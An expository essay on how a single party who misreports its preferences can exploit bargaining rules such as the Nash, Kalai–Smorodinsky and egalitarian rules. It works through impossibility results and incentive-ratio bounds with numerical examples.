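# How much one lying participant can exploit a bargaining system

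## Bargaining rules and what it means to lie to them

Two or more parties bargain when they could all gain by cooperating but prefer different terms. For example, an employer and a union both want a factory to stay open but disagree about wages. The modern theory took its form from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which derived from a few assumptions how much satisfaction each of two people should expect from the chance to bargain. That work led to the bargaining rule, a formula that picks an agreement based on the parties' preferences. An arbitrator or a piece of software could apply such a rule, but neither can observe those preferences directly. The rule has to rely on what the parties say they want, and a party may do better by saying something false.

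### Outcomes, utilities and the disagreement point

In the model, each party assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible agreement and to the failure to agree, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, because the parties may also agree on a lottery. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema, so they toss a coin. Each partner's utility from the toss is the average of their utilities from the two outings. If one of them gives the park 10, the cinema 0 and an afternoon at home 5, that person finds staying at home as good as the coin toss.

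The scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary. If a function $u$ describes a party's preferences, then so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash used this freedom to set each party's utility to zero when they fail to agree.

The disagreement point is the utility each party gets if they make no deal. A deal needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing. A party's ideal payoff is the most it could get from any deal that leaves no other party worse off than disagreement. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative makes one party better off without harming another.

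With two parties, a graph can show the whole problem, with each party's utility on its own axis and every possible agreement as a point. Lotteries fill in the straight lines between points. A bargaining rule uses only this graph and the disagreement point to choose one point. Kıbrıs observes that two negotiations with the same graph count as the same problem and get the same solution, even if they have little in common physically. This is convenient for theory, but it also means that a party can affect the result by changing the graph.

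### Three rules

Party $i$ gets utility $x_i$ from an agreement and $d_i$ at the disagreement point, and its ideal payoff is $a_i$. All three rules below select from the agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement.

The Nash rule maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement:

$$\max_x \; (x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

The product is zero if either party gains nothing, and for a fixed total it is largest when the gains are equal. Nash instead derived the rule from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all. The settlement should be Pareto-efficient, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and not depend on the arbitrary scale of either party's utilities. It should also stay the same if other options are removed.

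Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth condition in 1975. They wanted a different guarantee: if new options appear and leave the other party's ideal payoff where it was, a party should not end up with less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which follows from this change, gives every party the same fraction of its ideal gain and makes that fraction as large as possible:

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; \frac{x_i - d_i}{a_i - d_i}$$

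The egalitarian rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, drops the division and makes the smallest gain as large as possible:

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; (x_i - d_i)$$

This rule compares one party's points of utility directly with another's, so it makes sense only with an agreed unit, such as money.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two parties, A and B, are dividing 100 units of a good. Each values every unit equally, so if A gets $x$ units, A's utility is $x$ and B's is $100 - x$. Each party's ideal payoff is 100. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is zero for both.

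With honest reports, all three rules give each party 50 units. The Nash rule maximises $x(100 - x)$, which peaks at 2,500 when $x = 50$ and falls to 2,400 at $x = 60$. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets $x/100$ equal to $(100 - x)/100$, and the egalitarian rule sets $x$ equal to $100 - x$, so both also give $x = 50$. Nash likewise found that two bargainers make the same profit if they can pay each other in money and their utility rises linearly with money.

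The rules give different outcomes once the utilities differ in shape or scale. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate for membership negotiate the tariff $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If their utilities are $t$ and $1 - t$, the problem is equivalent to the 100-unit example, and every rule gives a tariff of one half.

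If the candidate's utility is $\sqrt{t}$ instead, the candidate is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure half of the good to a coin toss for all of it. All three rules then give it less of what it wants. The Nash rule lowers the tariff to 1/3, and the other two lower it to about 0.38. If the candidate's utility is again $t$ and the Union's doubles to $2(1 - t)$, the Union's tastes are unchanged, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules keep the tariff at one half. The egalitarian rule raises it to 2/3, which is worse for the Union, because the Union now seems to gain twice as much from every concession.

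These shifts follow from the formulas and involve no dishonesty, but they show how a party could benefit from lying. Under the first two rules, a party gains by seeming bolder than it is. Under the egalitarian rule, it can gain merely by reporting smaller numbers.

### What counts as a lie

Nash's original model left no room for lying about preferences, since he assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Without that assumption, someone has to supply the preferences. A mechanism is any set of rules for reaching agreement, including offers, votes, prices and payments; a bargaining rule is one kind. A party's report is whatever it tells the mechanism about its own preferences, and a lie here means a false report.

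A player can misstate how much he himself values an outcome, but not how much the other player values it. A reply under *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, a forum post with a picture proof that some lies pay under any symmetric and Pareto-efficient rule, makes this point. Often the choice of lies is even more limited. In the 100-unit example, everybody knows that both parties want more units, so A could hardly claim to want fewer. A can misstate only the strength of its preferences, such as how it feels about risk or how much trouble a deal would cause it. Kıbrıs separates this case from the one in which a party can also falsify its ranking of the outcomes, because that party has many more lies to choose from.

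Other dishonest tactics, such as breaking a signed deal, resemble this lie but raise different problems. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) assumes that the parties can talk, agree on a joint plan and count on its enforcement, and the same holds here. The liar carries out the agreement in full, because the purpose of the lie was to get that agreement.

Misreporting preferences also differs from lying about the quality of a good. A seller who hides a car's worn brakes deceives the buyer about what the buyer is getting. If A misreports its preferences and B ends up with 30 units, B receives 30 sound units and knows exactly what they are worth to B. B is instead mistaken about A, believing that A needed the larger share to make the deal worthwhile.

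A tough demand is also not a lie, as long as it is open. In the demand game that Nash analysed in 1953 and Kıbrıs describes, both players simultaneously name the payoff they want. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for. If they are incompatible, the players risk ending up at the disagreement point. A player who demands 70 of the 100 units makes no claim about how much those units are worth to anyone, so the other player has no false belief to act on. The demand becomes a lie only if the player backs it with a false account of its preferences.

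### One liar among honest parties

In the baseline case, exactly one participant lies. Everyone else reports truthfully and takes the other reports at face value. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* uses this setup, with an honest player X and a player Y who lies about his utility function. It also assumes that Y knows X's true preferences, which the baseline case does not require. How well a lie works depends heavily on how much the liar knows about the other side.

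The assumption that the honest party trusts the other side's claims suits an arbitrator or a program that must compute a settlement from the forms it receives. It suits an experienced haggler less well, since he discounts whatever the other side says. The assumption is still useful because it isolates what a participant risks by being honest.

Much of the economic literature addresses a different question. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, lets both parties choose which utility function to report and looks for equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither party could gain by changing only its own. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium exactly when no single liar could gain. When a single liar could gain, equilibrium analysis also considers how the others would respond, whereas the baseline case assumes they do not respond.

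In the tariff negotiation, the outcome depends on whether one side lies or both do. Suppose that both sides are equally risk-averse, with utilities $\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{1-t}$. With honest reports, the Nash rule sets the tariff at one half. If only the candidate pretends to be indifferent to risk and reports $t$, the tariff rises to about two thirds, by Kıbrıs's figures, and the honest Union loses a third of what it had. If the Union tells the matching lie, the tariff returns to one half, so looking only at the case with two liars would miss the harm that one can do. Two lies do not always cancel. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2013) describes a lie that serves a lone liar very well but usually leaves the parties at the disagreement point if both tell it.

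### Gain, loss and breakdown

Three quantities measure the effect of a lie. The liar's gain is how much more the liar gets by lying than it would have got by telling the truth. The honest parties' loss is how much less they get than they would have if the liar had told the truth. Breakdown is the joint value lost when the parties miss a worthwhile deal, reach it late or settle on a worse one. All three use the parties' true utilities, which measure what the outcome is worth to them, even though the reported utilities determine the outcome.

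Suppose that in the 100-unit example, A reports that carrying out any deal would involve a loss worth 40 units to it, when in fact it would lose nothing. According to A's report, a share of $x$ units brings it a gain of only $x - 40$, while B's gain is still $100 - x$. The Nash rule now maximises $(x - 40)(100 - x)$, which peaks at $x = 70$. The other two rules also give A 70 units, because that split gives both parties an apparent gain of 30, which makes the deal look fair to B.

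Suppose instead that A wrongly believes there are 200 units to divide and claims a cost of 110, hoping for a still larger share. Only 100 units are available, so no division would cover A's claimed cost. The rule produces no deal, and both parties get nothing.

| A's report | A gets | B gets | Liar's gain | Honest party's loss | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
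| A deal costs me 40 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A deal costs me 110 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 | 100 |

The first lie moves 20 units from B to A and destroys none. The second destroys all 100 and hurts both parties equally. In both rows the liar's gain equals the honest party's loss minus the breakdown, so a liar can profit even from a lie that destroys value if the honest party loses more than the amount destroyed.

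That sum is meaningful only because A and B both measure their utility in units of the same good. Utilities that have no common scale can't be meaningfully added. The incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a party can multiply its true payoff by lying, avoids this problem because it compares only that party's own utilities.

Some breakdowns are visible without a common scale because everyone ends up worse off. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If both report honestly, the Nash rule has Bill give up everything except the box and Jack everything except the hat. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Most of Bill's benefit comes from the pen, which is worth 10 to him and only 1 to Jack. Suppose Jack, hoping to get more for the pen, reports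 that it is worth 12 to him. Moving the pen would be wasteful on the reported figures, so the rule leaves it with Jack and arranges a smaller swap of the other things, with a lottery to even out the last item. Bill and Jack now gain only 4.5 each. This outcome is Pareto-efficient for the preferences they reported, but given their real preferences, both would rather have had the honest deal.

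## Why lying can pay, and how far a well-informed liar can go

The lies in the 100-unit example worked under three particular rules. A picture proof by Stuart_Armstrong shows more generally that no two-party rule that is both Pareto-efficient and symmetric always rewards honesty. A symmetric rule gives both parties the same payoff whenever their positions are interchangeable. The proof uses two small bargaining problems that become identical once someone lies.

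### Two problems that a lie makes identical

Players X and Y can choose one of five deals, or a lottery among them. In the easy problem, Deal 2 gives both players nearly everything they could want. In the hard problem, the best even compromise, Deal 4, gives each player little more than half of what they could want. Each entry in the table shows a deal's value to X, then its value to Y.

| | Easy problem, true values | Reported values after a lie | Hard problem, true values |
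|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Deal 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Deal 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Deal 4 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Deal 5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If both players are honest, the rule can select only one deal in each problem. The easy problem stays the same when the players trade places, so they must get equal payoffs. Deal 2 is the only efficient deal that does this, and it gives each player 0.95. The hard problem is also symmetric, because Deals 2 and 3 are mirror images, so the rule must select Deal 4, which gives each player 0.55.

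Suppose that in the easy problem Y claims that Deal 2 is worth only 0.4 to him. The rule then receives the numbers in the middle column. In the hard problem, X can produce the same numbers by exaggerating. She claims that Deal 2 is worth 0.95 to her, when it is really worth 0.6, and that Deal 3 is worth 0.6, when it is really worth 0.4. The rule depends only on the reports, so it must choose the same outcome in both cases.

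On the reported numbers, the only efficient choices are Deals 1, 2 and 5, lotteries between Deals 1 and 2, and lotteries between Deals 2 and 5. (Deal 3 seems to offer 0.6 to each player, but the right lottery between Deals 1 and 2 gives X just as much and Y about 0.62.)

If the rule gives Deal 1 any chance, Y gains by lying in the easy problem. He truly values Deal 1 at 1 and Deal 2 at 0.95, so any mixture of them is worth more to him than the 0.95 he would have got honestly. If the rule gives Deal 1 no chance, X gains by lying in the hard problem. The outcome is then Deal 2, Deal 5 or a mixture of them, which is truly worth at least 0.6 to her, more than the 0.55 she would have got honestly. Every efficient and symmetric rule therefore rewards at least one of these lies.

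Which lie pays depends on the rule. If disagreement is worth zero to each player, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both equalise the reported payoffs here. They select Deal 1 with probability 11/31 and Deal 2 with probability 20/31, which gives each player a reported payoff of 19/31, or about 0.61. Y's true payoff is 30/31, or about 0.97. The Nash rule selects Deal 1 with probability only 1/6, and Y's true payoff is about 0.958, still slightly more than he would have earned by being honest. The utilitarian rule, which Kıbrıs describes, maximises the sum of the payoffs and chooses Deal 2 with certainty. Under that rule, X gains from her lie but Y gains nothing from his.

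Y gains very little by lying in the easy problem. When the rule equalises reported payoffs, he goes from 0.95 to 0.97, while X falls from 0.95 to 0.61. Stuart_Armstrong notes that a proof of this kind shows only that some lie benefits the liar in some situation, not how large the problem is.

The proof needs both of its premises, efficiency and symmetry. If the players toss a coin and the winner decides, neither has a reason to lie, but the method is inefficient because each can expect only 0.5 in the easy problem instead of 0.95. If X always decides, Y cannot gain by changing his report because it has no effect, but the method is completely asymmetric.

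### Hurwicz's theorem on exchange

Economists had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier without assuming symmetry. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the general study of mechanisms, studied exchange economies, in which people own goods and may trade them. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no party can gain by making a false report. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no strategy-proof mechanism for a standard exchange economy can both produce Pareto-efficient outcomes and ensure that nobody loses by taking part.

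*Information in networked world* (Schwartz, 2016) states the theorem for all cases with at least two people and at least two goods. With a single good that everyone wants more of, there is nothing to swap, so a mechanism could leave everyone with what they already own. This would be efficient and give nobody a reason to lie.

Schwartz's sketch of a proof compares honest trading with trading in which both traders lie. A small barter example shows what a single liar can do. An apple grower has 10 apples, and she values a pear as much as two apples. A pear grower has 10 pears, and he values an apple as much as two pears. If we measure her utility in apples and his in pears, each starts with 10 units and would have 20 after swapping all their fruit.

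Other trades are efficient too, but they favour one side. The apple grower might get all the pears and keep some apples, or the pear grower might get all the apples and keep some pears. Every efficient trade leaves at least one of them with 20 units or less. Suppose some mechanism leaves the apple grower with 20 or less.

She now claims that a pear is worth only 0.6 of an apple to her. That is still more than the half-apple it is worth to him, so an efficient trade must give her all the pears if she keeps any apples. By her report, ten pears are worth only six apples, so she must keep at least four of her ten apples to be no worse off than before. The pear grower needs at least five apples to be no worse off.

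Every trade that is efficient on the reported values and acceptable to both therefore gives her ten pears and between four and five apples. These are truly worth 24 to 25 units to her, compared with at most 20 if she had been honest. The pear grower gets 10 to 12 units instead of 20 or more. If he had been the one getting 20 units or less under honest reporting, he could have told the corresponding lie about apples.

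The apple grower gets her leverage from the right to refuse, because a mechanism that never makes anyone worse off cannot impose a trade she says she would refuse. This argument does not depend on symmetry. Her lie also depends on knowing the pear grower's tastes. If she had claimed that a pear was worth only 0.4 of an apple, the pears would have seemed more valuable to him than to her, leaving no efficient trade.

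### Dictators and the right to refuse

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory, in the 1970s. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises it, the only strategy-proof mechanism in quite general settings is a dictatorship, in which one person chosen in advance always gets his favourite alternative. Armstrong's symmetry premise excludes dictatorship, so the two results are similar in form. But his does not simply follow from theirs, because the voting theorem in its usual form concerns mechanisms that pick a definite winner, while a bargaining rule may pick a lottery. Tossing a coin to choose the dictator is both fair and strategy-proof, so Armstrong needs the efficiency premise to exclude it.

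Even a dictatorship can give people a reason to lie if the other party may refuse a deal. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2013) considers a method that picks one designated party's favorite among the outcomes that everyone prefers to the starting point. The designated party has no reason to lie, but the others do, because a false report changes which outcomes count as acceptable. In the 100-unit example, suppose A is the dictator and B is guaranteed only some gain. If B is honest, B gets next to nothing. If B falsely claims that accepting any deal would mean losing 98 units, A's best acceptable deal gives B just over 98 units and leaves A with just under two.

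Barzanti and Mastroleo conclude that in two-party negotiation with such a starting point, every efficient method can be manipulated by at least one party, and by both if the method is also symmetric. Unlike in Armstrong's setting, the parties negotiate over continuous quantities, such as the division of a budget, and the method selects a definite settlement.

Armstrong's proof and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem are separate results, and neither contains the other, though one reader took the proof for a special case of the theorem. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) explains that the theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object, and that it implies some worthwhile trades will fail. In Armstrong's proof the liar can know all the payoffs, no money changes hands, and the players always reach a deal. Hurwicz's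 theorem is more closely related to the proof, since it also concerns whether an honest report is best in every case.

### The honest report as a menu

A single profitable lie is enough to show that a rule is not strategy-proof, but not how much a liar can take. According to Stuart_Armstrong, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose any deal he likes, as long as both parties do better than at disagreement. The honest party ends up with barely more than it would have had without a deal, and believes that the outcome was fair.

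The general version of the claim covers every bargaining rule. When B reports honestly, an outcome is admissible if the rule would select it for some report by A. If A knows B's report and can submit any report, A can obtain any admissible outcome by submitting a report that leads to it.

This is close to a tautology, and it is easier to see why if the rule is treated as a menu. Once B has handed in an honest report $u_B$, the rule $F$ attaches an outcome to every report $v$ that A might make. The outcomes that A can bring about in this way form the menu:

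$$M(u_B) = \{\, F(v, u_B) : v \text{ is a report open to A} \,\}$$

The other party's report determines a menu of possible outcomes, and A's report selects one of them. A's true report may not select the outcome A likes best. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when a true report always gets each party its favourite outcome from its menu. Rules designed to reach a compromise tend not to be strategy-proof, because they give an honest party a middling outcome when its menu also contains better ones.

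How much Armstrong's claim matters therefore depends on the size of the menu. If a rule always splits the 100 units evenly, the menu has one item and A has nothing to choose. In this example, the menu for each of the three standard rules contains every split that leaves both parties better off than disagreement. Armstrong's own proposal, the Mutual Worth rule, has an even longer menu because it can also accept a deal that makes one party worse off than disagreement if the combined utility is high enough. An honest party can therefore end up worse off by taking part.

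Barzanti and Mastroleo use the same idea in their proof. They consider a party's menu, which is the set of settlements it could bring about by varying its report, and show that if the party can never gain by lying, its menu cannot be a solid region. From a point inside a solid region, the party could always move a little in the direction it prefers and still be on its menu. The menu therefore has to be thin, like the edge of a rounded shape, with the honest settlement at the point the party likes best. They argue that in an efficient two-party method, the two parties' menus cannot both have that form.

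### Asking for 99 units

The 100-unit example shows what a liar has to report to get an extreme item from the menu. A wants the split that gives him 99 units and B one. B honestly reports that each unit is worth 1 to her. A reports that the 99–1 split is worth 1 to him, and he has to decide what values to report for the other splits.

The obvious choice is to call them worthless. Under the Nash rule, that would succeed if the parties could choose only definite splits, because every other split would give a product of zero. With lotteries it fails. The rule can combine the 99–1 split, with probability $p$, and the split that gives B everything. A's reported gain is then $p$ and B's is $p + 100(1-p)$, so the rule maximises

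$$p\,(100 - 99p)$$

which peaks at $p = 50/99$. B can expect exactly 50 units. A receives 99 units with probability 50/99 and nothing otherwise, so he can expect 50 as well. He would have got 50 by telling the truth.

To get more, A has to declare that the other splits are worse than no deal. This is Armstrong's basic recipe, and he adds that under the Nash rule the liar may have to reduce the declared values "by quite a bit" because of lotteries. In this example, A gets about 75 units on average if he claims that every other split is worth −1, and he gets the 99 units for certain only if he declares them to be worth −98 or less.

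The threshold comes from comparing B's gain with A's claimed loss when the lottery shifts. At the 99–1 split both reported gains are 1, so a small shift toward another split raises the product only if B gains more than A claims to lose. B gains 99 by going from one unit to 100. If A values the other splits at −98, he appears to lose 99 from the same move, so the product cannot rise.

The next table shows how many of the 100 units A can actually expect, depending on the rule and on what he claims about the other splits. B gets the rest.

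| A's claim about every other split | Nash rule | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | Egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 50 | 49.7 | 99 |
| Worth −1 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 99 |
| Worth −10 | 95 | 94.7 | 99 |
| Worth −98 | 99 | 98.7 | 99 |

The egalitarian rule is the easiest to exploit. It favours the party with the smaller reported gain, so A does not need to claim that any outcome is worse than no deal. He could keep his preferences in their natural order and report that each unit is worth only 1/99 to him. The rule then gives him 99 units so that his reported gain equals B's gain of 1.

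When the parties can use lotteries, a liar can push an honest party below half of its ideal payoff under the Nash rule only by calling other deals worse than no deal. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, proves that if neither party reports any deal as worse than disagreement, the rule gives each at least half of its ideal payoff, measured by the utilities they report. Suppose the rule chooses reported gains of $v$ for A and $w$ for B. All possible outcomes must then lie on or below the straight line from $(2v, 0)$ to $(0, 2w)$, because an outcome above it would allow a lottery with a higher product. One possible outcome gives B all 100 units. If A reports a value of zero or more for that outcome, $2w$ must be at least 100, so B can expect at least 50 units. If A reports a value below zero, neither the argument nor the guarantee applies.

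Barzanti and Mastroleo show that a liar's gain depends heavily on whether the parties can use lotteries. In their setting, where a settlement is always definite, a party can take nearly everything under the Nash rule by reporting its true gain raised to a high power. In the 100-unit example, if A reports $x^{99}$ for a share of $x$ units, the rule maximises $x^{99}(100 - x)$ and gives A 99 units. A's report still ranks larger shares above smaller ones and no share below no deal, but it makes small shares look almost worthless. If the parties can use lotteries, the same report suggests that A would gladly gamble for the whole, and the rule gives each party an even chance of getting everything, so A can again expect 50 units.

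Gómez's guarantee protects a risk-averse party less well, because such a party may get half of its ideal payoff from much less than half of the good. In the tariff negotiation with two risk-averse sides, the Union's utility is $\sqrt{1-t}$, which is still half its maximum when the tariff is 3/4. Under Gómez's formula for a report that turns the graph of possible payoffs into a straight line, the candidate reports $1 - \sqrt{1-t}$. The Nash rule then picks the midpoint of that line, which is a tariff of 3/4. This lie makes the candidate appear to enjoy risk, and it brings a higher tariff than pretending to be indifferent to risk, which brought about two thirds.

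### Why fairness and a fixed disagreement point do not help

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the liar must also consider the ideal payoffs, because the rule gives each party the same fraction of its ideal. When A claims that every other split is worth −98 to him, he changes his own apparent gains and also lowers B's ideal payoff, because almost every deal that would be good for B now seems unacceptable to him. The most B could get from a lottery that A would accept falls from 100 units to two. An outcome that gives B 1.3 units is then about two thirds of her ideal, and A also appears to get two thirds of his. By rating the other splits even lower, A can get as close to 99 units as he likes.

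Kıbrıs mentions a variant that measures each party's ideal over all possible deals, including those the other would refuse. B's ideal would then stay at 100 units, and one unit would look like a hundredth of that. For such cases Stuart_Armstrong suggests that the liar should exaggerate the value of some deal that the honest party hates. The rule will never select that deal, but it sets the liar's ideal payoff. He can then adjust the reported value of the deal he really wants until it seems to be an equally small fraction of that ideal. Armstrong considers the result worst of all for this rule, which gives up maximising anything in order to be fair and still leaves the honest party as exposed as before. In the 100-unit example, with other splits at −98, the rule's fairness is worth a third of a unit to B.

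A liar can still gain even if a court or a contract fixes the disagreement point, so that neither party can influence what happens if talks fail. Armstrong's picture proof still holds, because the lies in it change only the values of the deals. The lie about 99 units also still works. Disagreement was worth zero to both parties throughout that example, and A never claimed otherwise. He changed only the reported value of the deals relative to disagreement. Similarly, a contract can settle that a factory will close if talks fail, but the owner can still exaggerate how costly it would be to keep it open.

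If the disagreement point is fixed, B at least cannot end up worse off than with no deal under any of the three standard rules. In the 99–1 split, she ends up one unit better off than with no deal.

### What the liar needs

A report that every split except 99–1 is terrible would be hard to believe, because it implies that A likes getting 99 units but hates getting 98 or 100. Accepting only reports that rank larger shares above smaller ones would rule out this lie, but A can get the same result by inventing a cost, as he did earlier when he claimed a cost of 40 units. If he raises the claim to 98 units, all three rules give him 99. This lie preserves A's true ranking of the splits, and B may have no way to check it. So the liar does not need complete freedom to invent preferences, although the menu shrinks if he has to keep his claims believable.

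The liar does need to know the honest party's preferences and the range of possible deals, since these determine which outcomes he can get by lying. The figure of −98 came from B's valuation of the 100 units. If, unknown to A, any deal reduced B's payoff by five units, the 99–1 split would leave her worse off than no deal, and no lottery would look acceptable to both. A would get nothing, whereas he would have got 47.5 units by being honest.

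The other side's preferences may be easier to learn than they seem. One published method learns them during a negotiation, to help the parties reach efficient settlements. Barzanti and Mastroleo warn that one party could adapt it to exploit the other.

The claim about admissible outcomes holds even if the rule uses more than utilities, since any function of the reports creates a menu. But using only utilities tends to make the menu long. A rule that used the physical units could split them in half or cap each person's share at 60. The standard rules cannot, because they use only the graph of payoffs and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that this feature has drawn criticism on other grounds.

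A rule based on payoffs also cannot avoid the problem by using only the parties' rankings and ignoring how strongly they feel. Kıbrıs reports Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that, for two parties with infinitely many possible agreements, the only payoff-based rules that depend on rankings alone are dictatorships and the rule that always chooses disagreement. Shapley's result does not apply to an even split of the units, which depends on the units themselves rather than on payoffs, but an even split cannot adjust when some units are worth more to one party than to the other.

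Finally, somebody has to act on the false report. If the parties have agreed in advance to accept the result, it doesn't matter whether B believes A. If B can still walk away after seeing the result, A also needs her to believe him, or at least to prefer one unit to none. The 99–1 split looks even on the reported figures, which show each party gaining 1. But B can see that A is getting 99 of the 100 units. If she suspects that he invented his costs, she could refuse the deal and lose only one unit, while he would lose 99.

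## How much the liar gains and how much the others lose

When A falsely claims that any deal would cost him 98 units, he gets 99 of the 100 units instead of 50, and B gets one instead of 50. The incentive ratio, the usual measure of how strongly a rule rewards lying, reflects the near-doubling of A's payoff but not the fall in B's.

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, define the incentive ratio as a worst case. For a rule $F$, it is

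$$\gamma(F) = \sup_{u,\; i,\; v_i} \frac{u_i\big(F(v_i, u_{-i})\big)}{u_i\big(F(u_i, u_{-i})\big)}$$

Here $u$ stands for all the parties' true utilities, $v_i$ for a false report by party $i$, and $u_{-i}$ for the honest reports of everyone else. The fraction divides what party $i$ gets by lying by what it gets by being honest, both measured in its true utility from the disagreement point. The supremum (sup) is the largest value the fraction can reach or approach over all preferences, liars and lies.

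A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. If the ratio is 2, no lie can more than double the liar's payoff. Aziz and colleagues argue that a low ratio may be good enough in practice, because a liar has to learn the others' preferences and work out a profitable lie, and that effort may outweigh the gain.

The formula leaves out what happens to the honest parties. For an honest party $j$, the corresponding figure is the factor by which the lie divides her payoff:

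$$\frac{u_j\big(F(u_i, u_{-i})\big)}{u_j\big(F(v_i, u_{-i})\big)}$$

When A claims a cost of 98, his own factor is 1.98 and B's is 50.

### Why the Nash rule at most doubles a liar's payoff

Suppose two parties can use lotteries, disagreement is worth zero to both, and the Nash rule gives them $(x^*, y^*)$ when both are honest. As in Gómez's proof, every possible outcome $(x, y)$ must lie on or below the straight line from $(2x^*, 0)$ to $(0, 2y^*)$, since otherwise some lottery would have a higher product. In symbols,

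$$\frac{x}{2x^*} + \frac{y}{2y^*} \le 1$$

A's ideal payoff comes from a deal that leaves B no worse off than disagreement would, so $y$ is at least zero and $x$ is at most $2x^*$. An honest A therefore gets at least half of his ideal payoff. Lying cannot bring him more than his ideal payoff, because the rule never leaves an honest B worse off than disagreement would. So no lie can more than double the payoff A gets by being honest.

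The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same limit for two parties. It gives both the largest possible equal fraction of their ideal payoffs. That fraction is at least half, because a coin toss between A's ideal outcome and B's would give each of them at least half.

The egalitarian rule has no such limit, because it depends on the size of the reported numbers. Suppose each of the 100 units is worth 1 to A and 1/99 to B. With honest reports, the rule gives A one unit and B 99, so each gains 1. If A claims that a unit is worth 1/9,801 to him, the rule gives him 99 units. His payoff rises by a factor of 99, and a larger difference in scale would allow a larger factor.

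### Why the honest party can still lose almost everything

The limit on the liar's gain does not protect the honest party. In the original 100-unit example, if A claims a cost of $c$ units, A receives $(100 + c)/2$ units under all three rules.

| Cost A claims | A gets | B gets | A's payoff multiplied by | B's payoff divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 30 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 1.8 | 5 |
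| 98 | 99 | 1 | 1.98 | 50 |
| 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 1.998 | 500 |

A's factor approaches 2, which is the most it could be because A started with half of the good. B's factor grows without limit because A can make B's remainder as small as A likes.

Stuart_Armstrong's conclusion that a liar can do the worst possible damage under the Nash rule is therefore compatible with an incentive ratio of 2. Neither he nor Aziz and colleagues compare the two results, but the inequality above reconciles them. It guarantees each party half of its ideal payoff as calculated from the parties' reports, which may be false. When A rates every split except 99–1 at −98, B's apparent ideal payoff is only two units, and she gets half of that, one unit.

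### Many voters and one budget

Aziz and colleagues study groups of voters who divide a budget among projects. Each voter submits a list of the projects she approves of, and her utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects she truly likes. Brandl and colleagues had already shown that in this setting no efficient and strategy-proof rule can guarantee every voter a positive payoff. Aziz and colleagues therefore asked how small the gain from lying can be under a fair and efficient rule.

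The Nash rule, which maximises the product of all the voters' utilities, has a proven incentive ratio of exactly 2, however large the group. The result also holds if voters can report any concave utility function over budgets that is never negative and not zero everywhere. Even if several voters lie together, they cannot all more than double their payoffs.

The two-party argument is not enough to prove this. Let $p$ be the budget when everyone is honest and $q$ the budget after one voter lies. With $n$ voters, the inequality becomes

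$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{u_j(q)}{u_j(p)} \le n$$

On its own, this would let the liar multiply her payoff by almost $n$ if everyone else's fell close to zero. Aziz and colleagues show that the others cannot lose that much. When one voter joins the vote, whatever she reports, the product of the other voters' utilities keeps at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of its former value. The $n - 1$ fractions for the honest voters therefore add up to more than $n - 2$, so the liar can multiply her payoff only by less than 2.

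This step also limits the harm to the honest voters, although Aziz and colleagues do not pursue the point. In a group of 100, the honest voters keep on average at least about 99% of their payoffs, though one of them may lose much more. B had no comparable protection in the 100-unit example because A could describe a deal as worse than nothing, which the voters cannot do with any budget.

Rules that satisfy a condition called average fair share cannot have a ratio below 2. Under this condition, if a fraction of the voters all approve of the same project, their average utility must be at least that fraction. Suppose almost half of a large group want only a park, and almost half approve of every item on a long list of smaller projects. A few others each approve of the park and one item from the list. The list must get about half of the budget, so at least one item on it, say the library, gets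 very little. A voter who likes the park and the library can therefore expect a utility of little more than half.

She now leaves the park off her ballot. The library has no more supporters than before, but she now appears to approve of nothing else, so average fair share requires the list's entire half of the budget to go to the library. The park still gets the other half, so the whole budget goes to projects she likes. As the group and the list grow, her payoff approaches twice what she would get by being honest. In a version with 20 voters and three listed projects, it rises by a factor of at least 1.36.

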